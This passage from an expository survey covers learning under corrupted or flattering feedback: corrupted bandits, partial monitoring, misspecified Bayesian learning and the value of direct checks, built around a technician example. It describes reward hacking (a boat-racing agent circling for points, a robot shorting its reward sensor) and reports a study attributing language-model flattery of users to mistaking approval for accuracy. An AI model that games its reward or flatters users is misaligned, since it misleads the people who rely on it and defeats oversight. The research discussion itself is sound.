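Σₐ (KC + ln n) / Δₐ × ln(Kn).

Without corruption, this regret is larger than an ordinary algorithm's by about one factor of ln n, because the algorithm has to handle any value of C. Corruption raises regret in proportion to C.

In this model, the agent actually receives the altered result, as when a restaurant is worse for a week because of building work next door. When reports are false, only the genuine outcomes count. Lykouris and colleagues show that the same guarantee still holds, because the two ways of scoring differ by at most C. They also show that some loss proportional to C is unavoidable. If one action always succeeds, the other always fails, and the opponent makes them look identical for the first C rounds, the agent can only guess in those rounds and loses C/2 successes on average.

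Researchers later found algorithms whose regret bounds add C to the ordinary regret instead of multiplying part of it by C. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), such a bound is now the standard benchmark. Di and Gu's *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) achieves one for a harder problem, in which the opponent sees the agent's choice before falsifying the report. When d numbers describe each action, the corruption adds a term of order dC, and an existing lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

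All these guarantees weaken if a fixed share of reports is false. If one report in ten is false, C is n/10, and a bound that rises with C allows the agent to keep losing at a constant rate indefinitely. The bound is even less useful to the technician, because customers misreport 65% of resets and C is therefore at least about 0.65n. The most she can lose is 0.4n, from never posting a router, so a bound of 0.65n doesn't limit her loss any further.

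Better algorithms can't fix this. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) constructs a case in which the opponent shifts each action's average by just under half the gap between the best two, leaving a difference too small to detect in the time available. If all the reports were originally truthful, an opponent could hide the difference between resets and routers by falsifying a fifth of the reports on each, so that both got 40% yeses.

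The technician's customers misreport the results of 65% of resets and 35% of routers, but she can still find the better remedy because their chance of saying yes depends only on whether the line works. This opponent does more damage with far fewer false reports by treating the two remedies differently.

Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023), in *CRIMED*, designed a method for observations corrupted at a constant rate. Each observation is genuine with probability 1 - ε and otherwise comes from an arbitrary source, where ε is below one half. They note that no method is then sure to find an action's true average, even with unlimited data, and they prove that the agent also needs to know an upper limit on ε. For rewards that follow a bell curve with a known spread, they show that the gap between two actions must exceed a threshold that depends on ε for the agent to tell which is better. When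 it does, their algorithm achieves the lowest possible regret in the long run by comparing medians, which a minority of wild values can shift only by a limited amount. The technician's reports are yes or no, and the median is yes for both remedies, so comparing medians cannot show which remedy is better.

### When every report is favourable

The worst case for learning is a report that never varies. Researchers study such cases in partial monitoring, a theory of repeated choice in which signals may reveal little or nothing about results. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) completed the classification of the theory's finite problems, or "games", by how slowly regret can grow.

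A game is defined by two tables, both known to the agent, that give the loss and the signal for each combination of an action and a state of the world. The agent sees the signal but not the state or the loss. Regret is the agent's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight, for the worst possible sequence of states.

A small game shows what happens when every customer reports that the repair worked, whether or not it did. Each fault is caused by either a scrambled setting, which only a reset fixes, or a worn-out router, which only a replacement fixes.

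| | Loss if setting scrambled | Loss if router worn out | Signal if setting scrambled | Signal if router worn out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| New router | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |

The technician could face a series of n calls in which every fault is a scrambled setting, or one in which every router is worn out. She hears n yeses in either series, so she chooses each remedy with the same probabilities in both. Each choice is wrong in exactly one of the two series, so her expected failures across both add up to n, and in at least one series she can expect n/2 or more. Using the right remedy throughout that series would have led to no failures, so her regret grows in proportion to n however she chooses. Lattimore and Szepesvári use the same pair of tables as their example of a hopeless game.

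She now has a third option, which is to send an engineer who always finds the cause of the fault and fixes the line. Each visit is as bad as c unfixed lines, so its loss is c in both states. Its signal is the cause of the fault.

To find the better action, she has to estimate the difference between the actions' losses. A pair of actions, a and b, is globally observable if she can attach a number v to each combination of action and signal so that, in every state,

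sum over all actions of v(action, its signal in that state) = loss of a - loss of b.

For the reset and the router, this difference is -1 when the setting is scrambled and +1 when the router is worn out. Without the engineer, every signal is the same in both states, so no choice of numbers can make the sum differ between them. With the engineer, she can use -1 for "scrambled setting", +1 for "worn-out router" and 0 for every yes. If she occasionally sends the engineer at random, the average of these numbers over the visits estimates how much worse or better the reset is than the router.

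A pair is locally observable if this works using only signals from the two actions themselves, or from actions whose losses are a mixture of theirs. The conditions matter only for neighbours, meaning actions where a slight change in how common each state is can make one of them replace the other as the best choice. Lattimore and Szepesvári's classes are as follows, with the order of regret stated without constants or logarithmic factors:

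| Class | Condition | Order of regret | For a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | There are no neighbours, because one action is always at least as good as the rest | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | All neighbours are locally observable | n^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| Hard | All neighbours are globally observable, but not all locally | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | Some neighbours aren't even globally observable | n | 1,000,000 |

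The class of the technician's new game depends on c, the loss per call from a visit. If x is the proportion of faults that are scrambled settings, a reset loses 1 - x per call on average and a router loses x. At c = 0.3, the visit is the best choice whenever x is between 0.3 and 0.7, so it lies between the reset and the router. The game is easy because each pair of neighbours includes the visit, the only action that reveals anything. At c = 0.8, the visit is never the best choice, because the remedy for the more common fault loses at most 0.5 per call. The reset and the router are then neighbours, and the game is hard because neither reveals anything. Lattimore and Szepesvári put the boundary at c = 1/2, which still counts as easy. If c = 0, she can avoid regret altogether by always sending the engineer.

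*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) had given a simpler test for games with only two states, leaving out boundary cases such as c = 1/2. The test puts the actions that can be uniquely best in order, from the one that best suits the first state to the one that best suits the second. If there are at least two such actions, the game is easy unless two consecutive ones are both uninformative. In that case, the game is hard if some other action is informative and hopeless if none is. One of the paper's examples is a fruit grower who can sell each apple unchecked or taste it first. Tasting shows whether the apple is rotten but makes it unsellable. The game is easy because tasting is also the best choice when most apples are rotten, so the grower may learn while taking the best action.

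In a hard game, the agent has to get information by taking actions that are never worth taking for their own sake. If the technician orders m visits, her loss from them is proportional to m. Her estimate of which fault is more common will then typically be off by something like 1/√m, which may add a loss of about n/√m over all n calls. The total, m + n/√m, is smallest when m is proportional to n^(2/3). For a million calls, that means thousands of visits.

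Some successful bandit algorithms would never order a visit at c = 0.8, because they choose only actions that might turn out to be best, and the visit can't be. These include Thompson sampling and algorithms based on optimism, the principle behind Gajane and colleagues' first algorithm. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023) point out in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* that neither approach is enough in every game. They recommend choosing actions so that the square of the expected regret is small compared with the information gained, which is nearly optimal in all games with finitely many actions. A later section covers when a check is worth making in problems where the agent's actions also change the state.

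### When any report could be false

The technician's actual customers sometimes say no, but this helps her only if she can assume something about their errors. If the error rates could differ between remedies in any way, either remedy could be the better one, even though 83% of customers say yes after a reset and 89% after a router. For example, resets could cure 87% of lines and routers only 40%, if nobody says yes after a failed reset but 85% of customers say yes when a router doesn't fix the line.

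Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a general version of this for agents that move between states. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. The corruption is the same on every visit to a state, so averaging many observations doesn't remove it. In one of their examples, a program trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. In another, an imaginary household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

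"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a "no free lunch" theorem for agents whose true rewards and corruptions could be anything. Under that condition, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any agent could have.

The proof compares the original world with a mirror world, in which every true reward r becomes 1 - r and the corruption is changed so that the agent observes exactly what it did before. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and over t steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t. If the best possible behaviour in the original world earns M, the worst earns m and the agent earns G, then the agent's regret there is M - G. In the mirror world, the worst behaviour becomes the best and earns t - m, while the agent earns t - G, so its regret is G - m. The two regrets add up to M - m, so at least one of them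 is half of that or more. Choosing the world in which M - m is largest gives the theorem.

The same swap of success and failure left the technician with two solutions for the error rates, however many reporters she had. She could choose between them by assuming that customers prefer working lines. The robot can suspect that the shower's reward is false, but without a similar assumption it has equal reason to suspect the reward for baking cakes.

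Mild assumptions aren't enough to prevent large losses. Suppose that at most k of N risky states are corrupt, with k at least 2, that the agent can go anywhere and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Everitt and colleagues construct problems of this kind in which an agent that maximises observed reward loses 1 - 1/N per step in the long run, where the most it could lose is 1. Even a Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about true ones can lose just as much. After exploring, it stays in the state that looks best under its prior, and nothing it observes there can correct it. In the worst case, that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward.

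The result covers only the worst case. The Bayesian agent does as well as any agent could on average across the worlds it considers possible. It is most at risk if its prior is wrong or if corruption tends to occur exactly where the reported results are best, as in the boat race.

### Cross-checking and deliberate randomness

In standard reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other observation can contradict an inflated reward. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that can also learn about a state from elsewhere. In their simplest example, there are two states, at most one of which is corrupt, and every reward is 0 or 1. From both states, the agent observes that the first state's reward is 0 and the second's is 1. These observations must be right, because both states would have to be corrupt for either reward to be wrong. An agent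 that could observe each state's reward only from within that state could rule out only one of the four possible combinations of rewards.

If at most k states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2k different states. With more than 2k observations, the majority must be correct. The Bayesian agent's regret per step then falls to zero over time.

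Unlike the methods for estimating reporters' error rates, this one doesn't require independent errors. With k = 2, five sources are enough even if the two corrupt ones give the same false answer. But k has to include every source that a common cause could corrupt, so if three people all rely on the same green light, all three count toward k. The assumption that at most k sources are corrupt also suits faulty sensors better than mistaken judges. A sensor may fail only in the shower, but a supervisor with the wrong idea about showers will give the same wrong answer wherever the robot asks. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that errors like the supervisor's require different assumptions.

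An agent with no second source can still protect itself by not always choosing the best-reported option. Everitt and colleagues analyse quantilisation, in which the agent explores every state, then picks one at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. They assume that high rewards are common enough for at least a proportion 1 - δ of the N states to qualify. At most k of these are corrupt, and the others really are worth at least δ. The agent's expected reward per step is therefore at least

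δ × (1 - k / ((1 - δ)N)).

The best choice of δ is 1 - √(k/N), which limits the regret per step to at most 1 - (1 - √(k/N))². With one corrupt state in 1,000, the agent sets δ at about 0.97 and chooses from at least 32 states, at most one of which is corrupt. Its regret per step is at most about 0.06, whereas an agent that always chose the state with the highest reported reward could lose nearly all the reward available.

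Randomness helps when the corrupt states are the ones the agent would otherwise go to, but not when they are themselves scattered at random. It also matters whether the agent randomises over actions or over states. Everitt and colleagues describe a case with one good state and one corrupt state, where a single action leads to the good state and all the others lead to the corrupt one. An agent that occasionally picks a random action will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, while a quantilising agent picks randomly between the two states and gets the good one half the time.

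The bound also weakens quickly as corruption becomes more common. It allows a regret of 0.19 per step if 1% of states are corrupt, and 0.53 if 10% are. The technician has only two remedies, so if the reports on one of them may be corrupt, the bound is 0.91, which guarantees very little.

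## How repeated failure can look rational

Suppose the technician believes the company's claim that only 10% of customers whose lines are still broken press yes. This is true of customers who get a new router, because they have to plug it in and see whether it connects. After a reset, the figure is actually 80%. With both remedies, 95% of customers whose lines are fixed press yes. Resets still fix 20% of lines, and new routers fix 60%.

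| | Reset | New router |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 20% | 60% |
| True false-favourable rate | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| False-favourable rate she assumes | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Favourable share | 83% | 61% |
| Success rate she infers | 86% | 60% |

To estimate each success rate, she subtracts 0.10 from the favourable share and divides by 0.85. This gives the right answer for routers. For resets it gives 0.73 / 0.85, or 86%, which is more than four times the true rate, so she resets every line. She believes she cures 86 out of every 100 callers. She actually cures 20, and could have cured 60.

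### Why her model always fits

With the error rates she assumes, she would expect a success rate of 86% to produce 83% yeses, which is exactly what she sees, so no statistical test of the reports could show her that anything is wrong. She would notice a problem only if a remedy's share of yeses rose above 95% or fell below 10%, the limits of what her assumed rates allow.

Trying routers more often doesn't help, because her figure for them is already right. After 10,000 resets and 10,000 routers, her estimates would still be 86% and 60%, each with a margin of error of about one percentage point.

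Even if the reset stopped working altogether, 80% of its customers would still press yes, and she would infer a success rate of 82%. No decline in the reset could therefore make her switch. Router customers report failures more honestly, which makes the router look worse by comparison. If those whose lines were still broken pressed yes as often as reset customers in the same position, 89% of all router customers would press yes. She would then infer that routers fix 93% of lines and choose the router, the better remedy.

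Even with a smaller mistake, she would prefer the reset, as long as she is right about routers and puts the reset's false-favourable rate below 0.65. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026) studies people who learn from the choices of those before them but misperceive how they come to see those choices. They treat a missing observation as a definite choice, and even an arbitrarily small misperception of this kind can destroy learning.

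### Traps that exploration cures

An agent can also get stuck on a worse action even with a correct model and accurate feedback. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild showed that a bandit player who makes the best possible decision every time may still settle permanently on the worse arm. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) places his work among studies of agents who end up with incorrect beliefs because experimenting is costly.

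Suppose the technician sees every outcome. She knows that resets cure 20% of lines. A new router either cures 60% of them or is incompatible with the network and cures none, and she thinks the two are equally likely. She cares about each call 90% as much as the one before it. A single cure would prove that the router works, while each failure multiplies the odds that it works by 0.4. Three failures in a row therefore lower her belief in it from 50% to 29%, then 14%, then 6%.

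Trying another router instead of a reset is worthwhile only while she puts the chance that routers work above about 7%, so she gives up after three failures in a row. Even if routers do work, the first three tries will all fail with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. She would then use resets from that point on, although routers would fix three times as many lines. If she cared about each call 99% as much as the one before, she would give up only after six failures in a row, and the risk of wrongly abandoning routers this way would fall to 0.4%.

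The hot-stove effect is a related trap for agents who follow simpler rules. Jerker Denrell and James March named it after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. Suppose many technicians try a remedy that cures 60% of lines. Each drops it if the first attempt fails and otherwise keeps using it. The 60% who start with a success eventually learn the true rate, while the other 40% go on believing the remedy never works. The average estimate across all the technicians is 36%, even though every observation was accurate.

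The lasting error is to underrate an action, because an agent who overrates one keeps using it and discovers the mistake, while an agent who underrates one stops using it. Occasionally retrying the abandoned option would let both these technicians and Rothschild's player correct the error. The technician with the flattering customers instead overrates the reset. Continued use would normally correct her, but every new report contains the same error as the old ones.

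### Self-confirming and Berk-Nash equilibrium

Economists call the first kind of trap a self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent does what is best given her beliefs, and those beliefs are right about everything she observes while acting that way. They can still be wrong about what would happen if she acted differently.

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes an imaginary tribe who perform a ritual before dawn every day because they believe the sun wouldn't rise otherwise. Skipping the ritual once would show them they were wrong, but they have never missed a morning, so every sunrise fits their belief. The paper contrasts them with the story of a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People began breeding the snakes, some escaped, and the number of cobras rose. The governor's beliefs couldn't explain the increase, so he learned that he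 was wrong.

Esponda and Pouzo's Berk-Nash equilibrium extends the idea to agents with misspecified models. It has two conditions. The agent's action must be optimal given her belief, and she must believe only the hypotheses that come closest to the truth among those she considers possible. For yes-or-no reports, the distance between a hypothesis and the truth is

Σₐ π(a) × D(qₐ, q̂ₐ).

Here π(a) is the share of the time that the agent takes action a, qₐ is the favourable share it really produces, and q̂ₐ is the share the hypothesis predicts. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also appears in the lower limit on regret. The "Berk" in the name refers to a statistical result from 1966. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (Ghosh, 2025) summarises it as showing that a Bayesian who receives independent signals, and whose hypotheses exclude the truth, ends up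 believing whichever hypotheses minimise this divergence. The weights π(a) depend on the agent's actions, which depend on her beliefs, so we have to solve for her actions and beliefs together. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if an agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium.

The technician is in such an equilibrium. She believes that resets cure 86% of lines, so she keeps using them, and the reports that follow, 83% of them yes, fit her belief perfectly, with a distance of zero. Her belief can fit this well and still be badly wrong because she never observes cures directly. Esponda and Pouzo's main analysis assumes that people observe their own payoffs, and an appendix covers the case where they don't.

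Agents who see everything and experiment constantly can still stay wrong. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises him, and watches him perform again. The two performances are independent, so the instructor's comments have no effect. But he doesn't know about regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. If he criticises everyone below average and praises everyone above it, the students he criticises improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average and those he praises get worse by the same amount, so he concludes that criticism works.

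He has tried praise and criticism many times, so he doesn't lack experience with either. If he chose between them at random for one student in ten, but analysed all his students together, the apparent benefit of criticism would shrink only from 0.80 to 0.72. To correct the estimate, he would have to choose at random for every student or analyse the random cases separately, and his theory gives him no reason to do either.

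*Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016), a companion paper on decisions that change the agent's circumstances, defines a stricter equilibrium that must be robust to experimentation. This excludes false beliefs that survive only because the agent never tries the alternative. It doesn't exclude the technician's false belief, because she learns nothing new from trying routers.

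In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use the same theory to explain why language models flatter their users. A model that can't distinguish approval from accuracy treats the approval it gets for flattery as confirmation that it was accurate. Xu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and report that safe behaviour occurred only within narrow ranges of reward settings. They take the results to rule out explanations in which the system's model of the world is correct. That conclusion seems too strong, because a system can behave as if it held a false belief without holding one.

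### Blaming circumstances

The technician's trap depends on false reports, but *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) shows that an agent who is certain her ability is higher than it is can do increasingly badly even with accurate feedback. When results disappoint her, she blames something else that she is unsure about, such as her colleagues, and changes her behaviour to fit that explanation.

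A manager has to decide how much independence to give her staff. In a simple version of the model, the team's output is her ability plus the quality of the staff, minus half the gap between the independence she gives and the amount that suits their quality. Her ability and the staff's quality are both 0, but she is certain that her ability is 1. She starts with the correct view of her staff, and in each round she observes the output long enough to learn its average.

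| Round | Independence she gives | Output she expects | Output she gets | New belief about staff quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | -0.67 |
| 2 | -0.67 | 0.33 | -0.33 | -1.11 |
| 3 | -1.11 | -0.11 | -0.56 | -1.41 |
| Eventually | -2 | -1 | -1 | -2 |

Her tighter control makes the team's output worse, which she takes as more evidence against the staff. The process stops when the output is as bad as she expects. Heidhues and colleagues prove that her beliefs then pass a statistical test even with unlimited data, because the output varies randomly around her prediction just as her beliefs imply it should. If she could not have changed how much independence she gave the staff, her belief about them would have stopped at -0.67.

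Her estimate of her staff ends up further off when getting the decision right matters more. If output fell by 0.8 of the gap instead of half, she would eventually rate her staff at -5 and get an output of -4. An underconfident manager does much less damage. If she believed that her ability was -1, she would be pleasantly surprised by the output and give her staff too much independence. The poorer output would then correct part of her optimism about them. With output falling by half the gap, she would settle at a staff quality of 0.67 and an output of -0.33, compared with -1 for the overconfident manager.

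The error does no harm if output depends only on her effort and on the sum of her ability and her staff's. She would learn the sum correctly, so her mistakes about the two abilities would cancel out.

How an agent divides blame between herself and her circumstances can also depend on tiny details of her model. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) constructs a case in which blaming either one fits the evidence equally well. An arbitrarily small error in her model leaves both among the best-fitting explanations but moves her long-run belief from one to the other.

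Heidhues and colleagues assume that the agent never reconsiders her ability. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq (2019), in *It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation*, let her doubt it and move to a new environment. An overconfident person is too quickly dissatisfied and changes jobs too often. After failing in many places, she can no longer blame each one, and in the long run she makes the right decisions. An underconfident person who does surprisingly well credits a good environment, stays where she is and may never find out that she could do better elsewhere. Underconfidence therefore does more harm than overconfidence in their model, the reverse of what Heidhues and colleagues find.

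### What laboratory tests found

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, tested how overconfident people learn in an experiment with 171 men, mostly students. After an intelligence test, each man guessed a hidden number between -10 and 10 four times. The feedback after each guess depended on the number, the accuracy of the guess and his rank in the test, which he didn't know. The 79 overconfident participants overestimated their rank by about 30 percentiles on average. The table shows how far guesses moved away from the true number, relative to the first guess.

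| Participants | Second guess | Third guess | Fourth guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | -3.7 | -4.2 | -4.5 |
| Accurate about their rank | -0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Underconfident | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Overconfident men's guesses moved further from the truth as they received more feedback, while underconfident men partly corrected themselves, as the theory predicts. The overconfident group's change from the second guess to the fourth was statistically significant, though the last step, from -4.2 to -4.5, was not. The effect was about 40% smaller than predicted because some participants revised their opinion of themselves, but almost 80% of the overconfident men were still overconfident at the end. In another condition, where the feedback depended on someone else's test score, overconfident participants were more willing to lower their estimate of that score, and their guesses drifted less.

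Other experiments found weaker effects. In *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?*, Marray, Krishna and Tang (2020) gave people five short online tests and had a computer mark only half of their correct answers as correct. Participants saw their marks and knew that the computer made mistakes, but not how many. Marray and colleagues estimate that overconfident participants' belief about the share of correct answers marked as correct fell by 5 percentage points over the experiment, but a direct comparison of the first and last rounds showed no significant difference. Overconfident participants also cut the time they spent on the questions by about 14 seconds more per round than underconfident participants did.

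In *Mental Models and Endogenous Learning*, Özyılmaz (2023) ran a much longer test, with 1,000 rounds of investment decisions. At the start, 34% of participants were certain that their ability was higher than it was. They became too pessimistic about their projects and invested increasingly badly. But contrary to the theory, participants whose feedback depended on their own decisions did no worse than those whose feedback didn't. Özyılmaz's explanation is that abundant feedback weakened their certainty about their ability. People who say they are certain may still be open to evidence, even though under Bayes' rule no evidence can change a belief held with certainty.

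People may also interpret evidence in a biased way. In *Learning with Misspecified Models*, Galindo (2023) compared several explanations in an experiment and found that most participants credited good results to ability and blamed bad ones on circumstances. This bias explained their behavior better than a fixed false belief or a learning trap did. The equilibrium theories show how false beliefs can persist without this bias, but the bias may well account for more of the overconfidence that people actually show.

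### Why mixed feedback delays quitting

Even an agent with a correct model can keep repeating an action for a long time after it stops working. Suppose the reset has been curing 80% of lines, and then a network change makes it useless. The technician knows that s is 0.95 and f is 0.80. The change lowers her share of favourable reports from 92% to 80%. Each yes therefore multiplies the odds that the reset has stopped working by 0.80 / 0.92, or 0.87, and each no multiplies them by 0.20 / 0.08, or 2.5.

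After the change, she gets about four yeses for every no, so the yeses cancel most of the evidence from each no. On average, she needs about 42 reports before the evidence favours the reset being useless by 20 to 1. With honest reports she would need two, since each failure would multiply the odds by 5. Even 20 to 1 might not make her stop. If she had put the chance of such a change at 1% beforehand, this evidence would raise it only to 17%.

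Psychologists have long known of a similar persistence in animals. When an experimenter stops rewarding a response, the animal eventually stops making it, which is called extinction. Animals that were rewarded only some of the time generally persist for longer than those rewarded every time. This partial reinforcement extinction effect seems strange if rewards simply strengthen a habit, because the animal with fewer rewards should have the weaker habit.

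The psychologist C. R. Gallistel has defended a rational account of the effect. An animal should stop once it has enough evidence that the rate of reward has changed, and unrewarded attempts are weak evidence of change if they were common before. Using the same 20-to-1 standard gives:

| Chance of a reward before rewards stopped | Unrewarded attempts needed | Rewards missed by then, on average |
|---|---|---|
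| 90% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 29 | 2.9 |

The number of attempts varies widely, but the animal misses about two or three expected rewards in each case. The technician has a harder problem than these animals, because she keeps getting yeses after the cures stop.

Organisational researchers study the same persistence as escalation of commitment, in which people put more money into a failing project. The usual explanation is that they want to justify what they have already spent. Bowen (1987), in *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action*, argued that earlier experiments may not have shown people truly failed projects. The feedback in those experiments was equivocal, meaning it could be interpreted in more than one way, so participants faced a dilemma and weren't necessarily making an error. In his own investment experiment with 208 students, those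 who saw the feedback as clearly negative stopped investing, and those who found it more equivocal invested more. Giving people a standard for judging results also seemed to reduce reinvestment when performance fell below it.

Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999), in *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality on Escalation of Commitment*, tested the idea in two phases. Participants decided how much to spend on marketing a software product, and received either clear or highly equivocal feedback in the first phase. In the second, everyone received negative feedback. Participants with the equivocal history increased their spending, while those with the clear history didn't. As before, having a standard reduced escalation. Since both groups received negative feedback in the second phase, the difference came from what they had learned to expect in the first, much as in extinction.

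A slow response to weak evidence explains why people keep spending, but not why they would spend more. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) presents a simulation that produces escalation without any decision error, so escalation doesn't require an error, though real investors may still make one. Giving the same records to a newcomer with no past decisions to defend could separate the explanations. If the evidence is the whole reason for continuing, the newcomer should continue too.

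### Is the technician rational?

The case for saying that the technician is right to keep resetting lines has four premises:

1. She wants to cure as many lines as possible and has only the reports to go on.
2. She is certain that s is 0.95 and f is 0.10 for both remedies.
3. Given those rates, 83% yeses mean that resets cure 86% of lines, and 61% yeses mean that routers cure 60%.
4. An agent should choose the action that she expects to succeed most often.

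The third premise is arithmetic. The fourth has exceptions when exploring is worthwhile, but this technician already has plenty of reports on both remedies, so as she sees it, she has nothing left to learn. The first would fail if she could inspect some of the lines. If it holds, the argument depends on the second, and whether she is rational depends on what "rational" means.

She is fully rational in the sense of being coherent. Her probabilities don't contradict one another, she updates them by Bayes' rule, and she bases her choices on them. But someone who was certain that customers always lie would also be rational in this sense.

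A more demanding sense of "rational" requires beliefs to respond to evidence. The technician's estimate of the reset does respond, since she would infer a success rate of 47% and switch to routers if only half of her reset customers pressed yes. Her belief about the customers' false-favourable rate doesn't, because she has given every other rate a probability of zero, and no report can raise a probability of zero.

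Rationality can also mean choosing what works. She fails this test because she fixes 20 lines in 100 when she could fix 60. A colleague who always sends routers because he likes the packaging would pass it, though few people would call him more rational than her. Coherence also isn't always the best way to succeed. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2025) shows that when an agent's model is wrong, other ways of updating can do better than Bayes' rule.

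The technician arguably should never have ruled out flattery. People are often polite, and if the company measured its figure on router customers, she had little reason to apply it to resets. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq mention a standard criticism of theories about misspecified learning, that people should reconsider their starting assumptions when a long history contradicts their expectations. Nothing has contradicted the technician's expectations, so this criticism doesn't apply to her.

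She could also compare her model with a rival one. Galindo describes a theory of Cuimin Ba's in which an agent acts on one model but switches when another makes the evidence sufficiently more probable. The comparison wouldn't help her, because her model and the true one both predict 83% yeses.

The objection applies most strongly to her certainty about f. Suppose she had thought that f might be 0.80 for resets, and had treated every success rate as equally likely under either value of f. The favourable share would have to be between 80% and 95% if f is 0.80, but could be anywhere from 10% to 95% if f is 0.10. A share of 83% is therefore about 5.7 times as probable if customers flatter her. If she had initially given flattery a probability of slightly more than 10%, she would now give it nearly 40%. Her estimate of the reset's success rate would then fall below 60%, and she would send routers.

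With less doubt than that, she would keep using the reset however many reports she received. Giving flattery no chance at all was unreasonable, but she could make the same mistake about the reset from a more reasonable starting point. A technician who initially put the chance of flattery at 5% would raise that to 23%, still expect resets to cure 71% of lines, and keep using them.

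## When to check the outcome directly

The technician can't discover her mistake from her reports, but she can by sending an engineer to check a line. If she picks at random one of the many resets that customers praised, the engineer will find the line still broken with probability 0.64 / 0.83, or 77%. Under her own model, in which resets fix 86% of lines and customers praise only 10% of failures, that probability is 2%.

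The engineer is therefore about 45 times more likely to find the line broken if f is 0.80 than if it is 0.10. If the line is working, that favors 0.10 by a factor of about 4. Another 10,000 customer answers wouldn't change the odds, because both hypotheses predict 83% yeses.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the technician gives a 5% probability to heavy flattery (f is 0.80 and resets cure 20% of lines) and 95% to the company's account (f is 0.10 and resets cure 86%). She knows that routers cure 60%, and she has 100 callers left. Without checking, she will use resets. If customers are flattering her, switching to routers would gain 0.40 cures per call, or 40 over the 100 calls. A check that showed for certain which account is right would therefore gain her 0.05 × 40 = 2 cures on average.

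A real check settles less than that. To work out its value, treat the problem as a POMDP in which the hidden state is whether customers flatter her. The state never changes, and only checks tell her anything about it. If b is her probability of flattery and c is the cost of a check in cures, the value of her position is

V(b) = max{ 100 × (0.86 - 0.66b), 100 × 0.60, -c + Σₒ P(o | b) V(bₒ) }.

The three terms are the values of using resets, using routers and making a check. In the third term, o is what the engineer finds and bₒ is her belief afterwards. Finding a broken line raises b from 5% to 70%, and finding a working one lowers it to 1%. She should switch to routers once b passes 39%.

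| Checks ordered together | Extra cures expected over 100 calls |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.9 |
| Certainty | 2.0 |

She can do better by deciding after each result whether to check again. Suppose she orders a second check only if the first finds a broken line, and a third only if the first two disagree. This plan gains about 1.4 cures and needs 1.08 checks on average, because 95% of the time the first check finds a working line and she stops.

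When her belief is 1%, a single check is worth nothing, because even a broken line would raise her belief only to 31%, and she would go on using resets whatever the engineer found. But three checks together are worth about 0.3 cures, because two broken lines would change her mind. An agent that values checks one at a time can miss this and never start checking.

An agent who gives flattery zero probability never spends effort on a check, however many she considers, because she expects no result to change her choice. Checks that took no effort wouldn't help her either. If eight of ten praised lines turned out to be broken, the chance of that under her model would be below one in a trillion, but Bayes' rule would still leave the probability of flattery at zero. She needs a rule from outside the model, such as checking a fixed share of outcomes whatever she believes and dropping the model if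 the results are too improbable under it.

### Paying to see rewards

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that see the reward for an action only if they pay a fixed cost. Unlike the technician, these agents get no free reports, but they still receive the rewards they don't see. In principle, they should pay whenever the expected value of the information exceeds the cost, but calculating that value exactly is impractical even for a bandit problem of moderate length.

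Krueger and colleagues show that in a bandit problem the agent should do all its checking first and then stop. If it skips a check now, it faces the same decision next round with the same information and less time to use what the check would reveal. This holds for the technician only while the success rates stay fixed. If a network change could make the reset useless at any time, she would have to keep checking.

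The problem is "hard" in the partial monitoring sense, and optimism and Thompson sampling again give no guidance on when to check. Valuing one check at a time fails for the same reason as in the technician's case at a belief of 1%. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that looks further ahead, in which the agent estimates how many checks in a row it would take for the second-best action to catch up with the best. It checks if their total cost is less than a set multiple of the regret it expects from committing now. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it coped better with different costs.

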